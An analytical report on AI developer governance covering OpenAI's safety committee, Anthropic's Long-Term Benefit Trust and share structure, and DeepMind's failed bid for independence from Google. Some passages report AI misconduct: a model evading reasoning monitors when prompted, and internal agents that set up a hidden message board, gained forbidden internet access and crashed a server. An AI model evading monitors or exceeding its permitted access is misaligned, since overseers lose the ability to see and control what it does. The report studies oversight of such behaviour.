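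Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch, mentions the SSC or names the person who approved the release. A committee would have had plenty to question. OpenAI relied on monitoring Astra's written reasoning as a safeguard, but disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI responded that Astra was also less likely to break safety rules. The SSC may have had good reasons to accept this response, but the public cannot tell whether it considered the issue.

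### From giving advice to halting releases

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, which kept the power to decide. According to OpenAI (2024), Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it. Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards* lists three outside directors and six employees, including Altman, so the people whose work the committee examined outnumbered the outsiders two to one.

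In September 2024, Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Kolter became chair. OpenAI gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That wording left open whether the committee could act alone. The California memorandum settled the question in October 2025 by giving the power to the committee itself.

Christiano joined in September 2026. He and Kolter are the only members of the SSC who are not also directors of the company. In late 2025, the committee had three members who were company directors, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. If all three remain, they have three of the committee's five votes.

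California is entitled to advance notice of changes to the SSC's authority but not its membership, so the Foundation's board could replace a cautious majority without telling the state first. The board's choice of chair would be limited to Kolter and Christiano, though, because the chair may not sit on the company's board.

### What the mission-only rule does

The memorandum also requires company directors and members of the SSC to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

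Suppose delaying a model would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the cost against the reduction in risk. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' loss of the $2 billion. This rule gives them a strong defence if shareholders sue over a delay, which is probably its most useful effect.

The rule is much less effective at forcing a delay, because directors with a motive it excludes can often find a permitted argument for releasing early. A director may argue that an early release helps the mission because revenue pays for safety research, or because a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. OpenAI presented Astra partly as a tool to help defenders find and fix security flaws, which is a mission-based reason to release it.

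Its scope is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", and asks whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the terms cover everything from catastrophic weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health. However, the memorandum applies the mission-only rule to directors and the SSC without mentioning the company's officers. Altman is a director, but he decides on releases as chief executive, and anyone he designates to make those decisions may not be a director.

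### The committee's record before and after the Hugging Face attack

In 2025, Kolter would not say whether the SSC had ever used its power. In May 2026, he testified about the two formal requests for delay, which met no resistance. He added that the committee had "many other times" asked for more information before its final review, and that those questions had also delayed models. This is good evidence that the SSC does more than approve what management sends it. But Kolter did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why, and managers who accept a short delay might still resist a long one.

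The July attack was a harder test, because it began with a model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first messaged one another on May 12. By late May, a team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents' traffic crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and the agents soon had a new message board.

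The SSC could have intervened if it had known, since its remit covers model development as well as deployment. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether anyone had told it. OpenAI says even the leaders handling the July server incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. If so, a committee of part-time directors is unlikely to have known either.

On July 24, an OpenAI spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but has not said whether the SSC asked for this. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run or approve a restart. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its August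 summary of these changes, OpenAI did not say when staff must inform the SSC.

The attack exposed a weakness in any system that relies on approving releases. Models can do damage during testing, months before a committee's final review. Legal obligations may not fill this gap. OpenAI wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union, but it covers internal use in only some cases. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on other laws.

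### Six tests of independence

Audit committees are a useful comparison because their part-time directors also check an account that full-time managers have prepared. Enron collapsed even though an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school chaired its audit committee. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which led to much stricter rules for the audit committees of listed companies. Even controlled companies must follow the main ones.

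| Test | OpenAI's SSC | Audit committee of a listed American company |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The Foundation's board, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board | The company's board, but every member must be independent |
| What financial interests may they have? | OpenAI has not published its detailed conflict rules | They may own shares, but may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company |
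| Do they have their own staff? | None that outsiders know of | They can hire advisers at the company's expense, and the outside auditor reports to them |
| Can they get information directly? | The chair may attend company board meetings and receives the board's safety information | They can question the auditor directly and must provide a channel for anonymous complaints from staff |
| Do they have a binding veto? | Yes, over releases | Not over business decisions, but they hire and can dismiss the auditor |
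| Must they report publicly? | The memorandum requires an annual report from the company, not from the SSC | Yes, every year |

The SSC clearly passes only the veto test. On financial interests, the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the memorandum, reports that D'Angelo, an original SSC member, owns equity in Cerebras. Cerebras is a supplier that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Such a stake gives him a reason to want OpenAI to grow, although the rule against weighing shareholders' interests still applies to him.

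The SSC's most serious problem is probably a lack of information. Kolter's right to see what the company's board sees is valuable, but in early July 2026 the people running the incident response apparently lacked the important facts, so the board probably did too. An audit committee has an outside auditor to look for what managers have missed, whereas the SSC relies mainly on employees, some of whom may have become less willing to speak. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Their letter gives one side of a dispute, but the SSC could investigate the risk for itself.

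The SSC's expertise partly makes up for its lack of staff. Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence better than most directors, and Kolter's testimony suggests that withholding final review is an effective way to get answers. This works when a model is waiting for release, but it doesn't help with issues nobody has told the committee about.

The law also strengthens an audit committee's position, because a listed company must file accounts with an auditor's opinion. An auditor who refuses to sign can therefore cause a crisis without having a veto. A developer can release a model without an outside evaluator's signature. If OpenAI lists its shares, its business will need an audit committee that meets the legal standard, but the SSC will not have to meet that standard.

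### Who decides at other developers?

The leading American developers all leave the first decision to executives or internal panels, but they differ in whether a body of the board has a defined role in it. The table is based on the safety frameworks the five other companies published in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the others may have changed theirs.

| Developer | Who decides on a model with dangerous capabilities? | Which board body reviews the decision? |
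|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The SSC, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision before release, but the policy gives them no specific veto |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate | None named; Alphabet's audit committee oversees major risks in general |
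| Meta | A leadership team | None named; Meta's audit and risk committee oversees risk in general |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | None named for individual releases; a public policy committee oversees responsible AI |
| xAI | No named decision-maker for releases; "risk owners" handle particular risks | None named |

A board does not need a special committee to overrule its executives. The directors of Anthropic or Alphabet could stop a release by majority vote. A committee helps because its members have a duty to review a model before release, rather than only after a director happens to hear concerns about it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that the board make release decisions.

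Delaware law gives directors some reason to set up regular safety reporting. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, its most important risk. A developer's directors could face a similar claim if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. But the ruling requires only a good-faith effort to monitor the risk, which a board can make without giving any committee a veto.

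### What outside evaluators can tell a board

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer, could give a board some of the independent evidence that an auditor provides. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with more limited agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

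The most useful term for the SSC in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is that Transluce will send it complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to it. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. They will be able to read transcripts of past training runs and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of them internal. The SSC would then have evidence that didn't come through the managers it oversees.

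Transluce's access still depends on OpenAI, which approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, the kind that drove the July attack, so for those models the public will have to trust the SSC to act. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project: six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors disclose them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it could also delay a warning.

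Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but calls the partners credible and welcomes the work because nobody forced OpenAI to allow it (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

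Even with better access, these evaluators would be less independent of management than auditors are. An audit committee chooses the auditor and can replace one who is too close to management, whereas OpenAI's managers negotiated the evaluators' terms and control what they see. The SSC could change this by using its claim on the company's resources to commission its own assessments, including of models still in training.

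## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It cannot dismiss an executive or halt a release, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a model but does not choose directors. Since Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, its seven founders have controlled the election of Anthropic's other three directors and almost every other shareholder vote. The trustees can change what the company does only through the directors they choose, and the founders may be able to interfere with that choice if enough employees support them.

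### What the trust is for

In 2023, Anthropic said its main reason for creating the trust was that most people whom a dangerous AI system might hurt have no contract with its developer, so they can't bargain with it as customers, workers and suppliers can. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but they answer only to shareholders and so have more reason to please shareholders. Anthropic therefore made the trust a new kind of shareholder. The trust holds a special share, Class T, and must use it to make the company balance investors' returns against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. The stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

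The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Existing trustees now elect new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of one appointment. This gives the company a say in who oversees it, though not a veto. Because terms are short, a trustee who quarrels with management will also need colleagues' votes within months. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

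The trustees advise the board and management. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the company's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They get advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter in force in October 2026: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

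Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block major decisions. The trust can probably block charter changes that would harm the Class T share, because Delaware law gives an affected class its own vote. On other matters, the terms that Anthropic and loops describe give the trustees only advance notice, and they would have to rely on the directors they choose to act on it.

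Anthropic phased in the trust's power. A forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the company's investment documents in 2021 but was not due to elect a director until 2023. In 2023 Anthropic created the Class T stock and promised the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, gaining seats as time passed and the company raised money. In February 2026, when the trust's directors held half of the filled seats, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The trust's directors became a majority in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

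### The trustees and their directors

In October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

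Turnover has been high. Only Shah remains of the five trustees Anthropic announced in 2023. Paul Christiano, another of the five, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), but was not among the trustees nine months later.

The trust's directors in October were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Hastings is the lead independent director, and the other two make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops.

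The trust's directors therefore had a majority for only a few weeks, and then held three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Because the trustees left the seat empty, he could have the deciding vote whenever their directors disagreed with the other three.

Before the listing, common shareholders elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Holders of preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' special share now controls all three seats, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own. An early version of the prospectus put the Amodeis in two of the seats and left the third open, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republished a Reuters report.

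### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only Class A trades publicly. The table follows Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, with details from Lichtenberg.

| Class | Who holds it? | What can it vote on? | Does it carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
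| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

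General matters include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class F and Class T shares have separate powers, so the founders' 50.1% does not count when the trust elects a director, and the trust has no vote on general matters.

Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares usually become Class A shares, which do carry votes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, amounting to about 5% of the company.

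### The founders' 50.1%

The founders need the Class F share because they own little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, which on Lichtenberg's figures is about 1.4% of Anthropic, or 10% for all the founders together. If they vote those shares the same way as Class F, they have at least about 55% of the general vote. They have promised to give away most of their Class A stock, but even if they gave away all of it, they would still have 50.1%.

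No founder has this power alone. The Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, votes it as a majority of its members decide, so Amodei needs the support of three other founders. Musk and Zuckerberg each control a majority of votes at their companies by themselves. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies the charities cannot revoke. Those shares increase his influence but do not give him control of the LLC.

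If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders divide 60 to 40 on a proposal, so do the Class F votes and the total. Public investors then have the influence they would have at a company with one vote per share. With seven founders voting yes or no, a deadlock would require someone to abstain. A deadlock becomes more likely if departures leave an even number of founders.

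The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Founders can lose their membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan. That report also mentions founders' "successors", so the share could outlast the founders' careers if they can bring in replacements.

Once the share lapses, Class A holders will decide general matters by themselves. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which protects it against a quick takeover but might also slow down the trust. By default, directors on a staggered board can be removed only for cause, so the trustees would need cause to remove their own directors unless the charter makes an exception for Class T.

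### The employee vote

Employees may be able to check the trust's power through Class E. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's prospectus is compatible with this, since it gives the trust authority over Class T directors only "generally".

Employees' check on the trust can apply only to the four Class T seats, because the trust elects no other directors. The founders already control the other three seats. Neither Anthropic's phrase "certain limited matters" nor Popular AI's description of Class E as a vote on "specified protections" makes clear which decisions about the four seats employees can reverse. A vote on new appointments would let employees keep someone off the board, but a vote on removals would do much more to protect a chief executive, because employees could keep a director whom the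 trustees wanted to replace.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the board's nominating committee, so she takes part in the decision if that committee chooses which of the trust's picks go to an employee vote. Nasdaq allows her to sit on the committee because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company.

There is a reasonable case for asking employees. They know more about the models than trustees do. OpenAI's staff also showed in 2023 that they could reverse a dismissal without a formal vote, and holding one might at least give the trustees time to explain themselves. But Anthropic's employees work for the executives whose future might be at stake, and many could lose money if a leadership fight lowered the share price. Anyone who joins a rival also forfeits their Class E stock, as Rijo reports, so critics who leave for another lab lose their vote.

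### If the trustees wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees want to replace Dario Amodei and all seven founders object. If the trust decides by simple majority and still has four members, three trustees must agree. They cannot dismiss him themselves, so they need a majority of the directors present at a board meeting to vote for it.

| Directors present | For dismissal | Against | Result |
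|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, with the trust's four in agreement | 4 | 3 | Amodei loses his job |
| All seven, with one trust director siding with the founders | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Six, with one trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | He stays unless someone else has a casting vote |
| Five, with one trust seat empty and Amodei out of the room | 3 | 2 | He loses his job |

If their fourth seat is still empty, the trustees should fill it before any vote on removing Amodei. Otherwise the result could depend on whether he attends the meeting. He probably could not use the old charter's casting vote to save himself, because a vote on his own job is an obvious conflict of interest, but a tied motion would fail even without it.

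Even with a full board, the trustees need the votes of all four of their directors to dismiss Amodei. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and they may honestly think he should stay. If two refused to dismiss him, the trust could remove both and elect replacements. The founders' 50.1% would not count at either step. The founders also could not outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats, because Class T directors must make up a majority of the authorised board.

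An employee vote could stop the trust from replacing directors, if the vote covers removals or new appointments. It would be a less obvious obstacle if the four existing directors were already willing to act, because the board, not the trust, decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. The trustees' safest course is therefore to appoint directors with independent judgment well before any dispute. Replacing directors during a crisis would give the founders time to organise employees, and perhaps a vote in which those employees could block the replacements.

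Amodei would not lose his board seat if he lost his job as chief executive. His seat depends on the founders' share, so the other founders could keep him on the board. He might also keep his vote in the Founder LLC if the board dismissed him without cause. But the founders' three directors could not reinstate him as chief executive if the trust's four directors opposed it. To replace the chief executive, the founders would need at least one of the trust's directors to agree.

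After that, the trustees might face a revolt like the one at OpenAI. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and run important parts of Anthropic, so if they left, many employees might follow. Money would be a less immediate problem than it was for OpenAI's board. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, according to Zinner. A new chief executive could pay the bills for a while without pleasing investors. But Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic could miss after a mass departure.

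### Who can change or dissolve the trust?

Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders to agree on most changes to the trust. It also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

For a long time, outsiders had only a vague description of the rules for changing the trust's terms. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman described a charter he had obtained from the state of Delaware. He thought the voting thresholds for such changes were the only new information of moderate importance in it. One route under that older charter required 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding the trust's stock and non-voting preferred stock. Another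 required majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. Reports give a threshold of 85% for the period after November 2025.

Anthropic has since replaced that charter, so neither percentage can be relied on for the present rule. loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to dissolve the trust against the trustees' wishes was therefore probably in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement on October 26, as an exhibit to its prospectus, along with the founders' agreement.

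The founders' new share would matter a great deal under a rule like the old one. If changing the trust took 85% of all general votes, including Class F, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which are their own. At a 75% threshold, they would need about half of the Class A votes. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders, because Class A has only 49.9% of the votes. Such a rule would protect the trust much better from investors than from founders with public support.

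The company and some long-standing shareholders can also sue to enforce the trust's terms. If the trustees tried to replace Amodei, the founders could argue in court that doing so ignored the trust's purpose. They might lose, but a lawsuit could delay the trustees while employees and investors took sides.

### Is the trust powerless?

When the trust's agreement was secret, Stein-Perlman first suggested that the trust might be powerless, however good its trustees were. Shareholders could apparently change or abolish it, and Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. After reading the charter, he called its "absence of badness" a small positive update but said that all his concerns still stood in some form. He had also worried about shareholders' right to enforce the trust, but someone independent told him that such clauses are normal and matter only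 if the trust breaks its rules. He welcomed that answer but remained somewhat suspicious.

Anthropic and its lawyers defended the failsafe as a precaution in an experiment. The company did not expect to get everything right at the first attempt, and an override lets shareholders fix a bad design. Morley and colleagues wrote that the majority needed for an override would grow because the company would gain experience and its technology would become more powerful. The risk of early mistakes is a good reason to have an override, but a weaker reason to keep its terms secret for three years, because outsiders could not tell whether it was a careful failsafe or an easy escape. The disclosure in October addressed that complaint, but by then the trust had been choosing directors for years.

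Based on the newer documents, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through Class F, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The present membership supports that view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are supposed to know well, but none of the four is known mainly for work in it. The first five trustees included Christiano, who was running an alignment research centre at the time. Bernanke and Shah may be better judges of an organisation in trouble than an AI researcher would be, but they would depend more on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

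Some critics think mission guardians like Anthropic's trustees have too much power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare AI developers with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream company that has fought with its owner, Unilever, over political activism. According to Fortune (2026), they count Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only for-profit companies that have ever installed mission guardians who can override investors. Investors who dislike the decisions of Anthropic's trustees cannot simply vote them out. This disadvantages shareholders, but it is also the purpose of the arrangement, because trustees whom investors could easily replace would have little reason to put anyone else's interests first.

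It is therefore too strong to call the trust powerless. On a full board, four directors could dismiss Amodei, and the founders' general voting majority would not stop them. Ordinary directors at Meta or SpaceX could not make a founder's dismissal last. The trust's power is most doubtful when the directors it appointed disagree with the trustees, because the trustees would then have to replace them, and employees may have a say in that.

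The trust's record offers little evidence of how it would behave in a dispute. Its known decisions are appointments of trustees and directors, and no public record shows it removing a director or opposing management. It contributed a closing commentary to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* by Anthropic (2026), but that is the company's publication, and loops notes that the trust does not have to make any public filings. The trustees may have influenced management privately. But they left one of their four board seats empty for more than four months in 2026, even though their directors had no majority without it.

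## Why did DeepMind fail to win independence from Google?

Anthropic set up its trust while it was an independent company. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI lab, sold to Google first and then spent about six years asking for similar outside control. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It has since merged DeepMind with its own AI research group and moved the last founder still leading the lab out of daily management.

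### What the founders obtained in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million (Hurn, 2017, *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*). Facebook had also wanted the lab, so the founders could ask for more than money. Google promised an ethics and safety board. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from July 2026, says Hassabis sold on condition that the military would not use the technology. In a Verge interview copied by TechYes, Hassabis said the agreement also let DeepMind pursue research into general AI.

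The most ambitious term stayed secret until 2019, when The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale closed. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. On paper, this went further than Anthropic's trust, which has no direct control of the technology.

Once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind and could choose its directors, which weakened the agreement between them. Two parties can normally cancel a contract if they both agree, so Google could have released itself from the promise unless the founders or some outsider also had a right to enforce it. Neither company has published the agreement.

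The public first heard of the board through a leak, and accounts differ on whether it ever met. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) says it convened in early 2016 and that its members were still unknown. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), dates the first meeting to August 2015. But a former employee told Parmy Olson, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, that the board "never existed, never convened". It most likely met once or twice, then lapsed without deciding anything.

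The choice of outside members for the safety board also hurt DeepMind's bid for independence. Elon Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended the board's meeting and then backed OpenAI, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post that quotes Mallaby. OpenAI launched in December 2015, four months after the date Mallaby gives for the meeting. Google and DeepMind therefore had a fair reason to be wary of outsiders, although they could have replaced them and kept the board. Instead, in 2017 DeepMind opened an ethics research unit that had no authority over Google.

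### The designs for a separate DeepMind

The founders first wanted DeepMind to be a separate company with its own board. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet, and DeepMind became an Alphabet company outside Google. This gave the lab some distance from Google's product managers. But under English law a company's shareholders can remove its directors by majority vote, so having its own board would not have protected DeepMind from Alphabet, its owner.

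In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to leave Google and become a "global interest company". Olson reported that the term had no legal meaning. The leaders planned a review board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders. One person who saw the shortlist said it included Barack Obama. At one point the leaders also proposed a partial spin-out that would have left Google with a stake.

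They later settled on a company limited by guarantee, an English legal form that many charities use. Such a company has no shareholders. Its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails, and usually elect the directors. DeepMind's founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays Olson's report. Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to use it, on the condition that the research not be used for weapons or surveillance.

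| Design | Who would have appointed the directors? | Who would have controlled advanced AI? | What would Google have got for its money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Alphabet company | Alphabet, as owner | Alphabet, subject to the 2014 agreement | Full ownership |
| Global interest company | Unsettled, since the name had no legal meaning; the review board would have mixed Google, DeepMind and outsiders | The new company, under an ethical charter | A remaining stake, if the spin-out was partial |
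| Company limited by guarantee | Its members | The new company, within the terms of Alphabet's licence | An exclusive licence, but no shares |

The last design would have protected AGI from Google much better than from DeepMind's own leaders. If the founders had been the members, or had picked them, the leaders would have kept control of an organization that was legally a charity. Outside members with real power over decisions would have prevented this, but the founders would have needed to find people who understood the work and had no plans to fund a rival.

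DeepMind made serious plans to split from Google. It registered new companies in 2019 to prepare for the split, and in 2020 its managers discussed with Google and outside lawyers whether the two sides would share code and software bills.

### Why Google said no

Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the talks on independence were over. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). People familiar with the plans told Olson that the proposed structure made no financial sense for Alphabet, because it had invested so much in DeepMind and was willing to keep paying.

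DeepMind could not easily have supported itself financially. It lost £477 million in 2019, more than Google had reportedly paid for the company, and Alphabet forgave £1.1 billion of its debts that year. It made its first profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. An independent DeepMind would still have depended on Alphabet for both its revenue and its computers.

Other investors might have replaced Alphabet's money, as Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. But they could not have bought DeepMind unless Alphabet agreed to sell, and Alphabet owned the company that held the lab's code, models and patents. The researchers could have resigned and started again, but without any of those assets. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 to restore the company they already had, whereas DeepMind's staff would have been giving up a rich employer for a new legal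 structure.

Google also had more to lose as the talks went on. Its products were already using DeepMind's research on speech and energy use, and deep learning was becoming central to its business. Under the founders' final plan, Alphabet would have paid for everything but had no vote on what happened to the most valuable result. Alphabet's exclusive licence would have been valuable, but the new company would have decided whether a proposed use broke its terms.

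Both of these problems were predictable in 2014. DeepMind sold because it needed money and computers, and Google bought because it expected the research to become valuable. The more avoidable mistake was selling without a promise that someone outside Google could enforce. No known term of the 2014 deal required Google to let the lab go by a set date or penalized it if the ethics board stopped meeting, so Google could refuse independence with almost no legal risk.

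### Would an independent DeepMind have been safer?

There is a respectable case for Google's refusal. Alphabet is a listed company that must publish audited accounts and answer to securities regulators, and its shareholders can sue it. A company limited by guarantee would have had no shareholders to hold it to account, and there was no special reason to trust its founders. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules.

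The argument is weaker than it looks, though. Shareholders cannot overrule Page and Brin, who together hold most of Alphabet's votes. British regulators would also have had authority over an independent DeepMind, as the hospital case shows. Google's own attempt at outside oversight was a weak check because the company could abolish it. In 2019 Google set up an eight-member council on AI ethics, which was to meet four times that year, but cancelled it after barely a week when several appointments caused an outcry (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

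Military work is the clearest test of what the founders lost. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In April 2026, it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). One of them, safety researcher Alex Turner, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a proposal before the deal, and that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, where it languished until Google signed. Turner says the contract has no restrictions on killer robots or mass AI surveillance.

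A licence that banned those uses would have given an independent DeepMind grounds to object, but DeepMind may not have objected. In the 2025 post he co-wrote to explain why Google was changing its principles, Hassabis argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. If he had run an independent lab, he might have agreed to relax the licence. Independence would have protected the ban only if someone other than the founders could also have insisted on it.

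### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google suddenly needed a competing product. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, the company's other main AI lab, under Hassabis. Alphabet owned both, so it did not need the consent of any outside shareholder or trustee.

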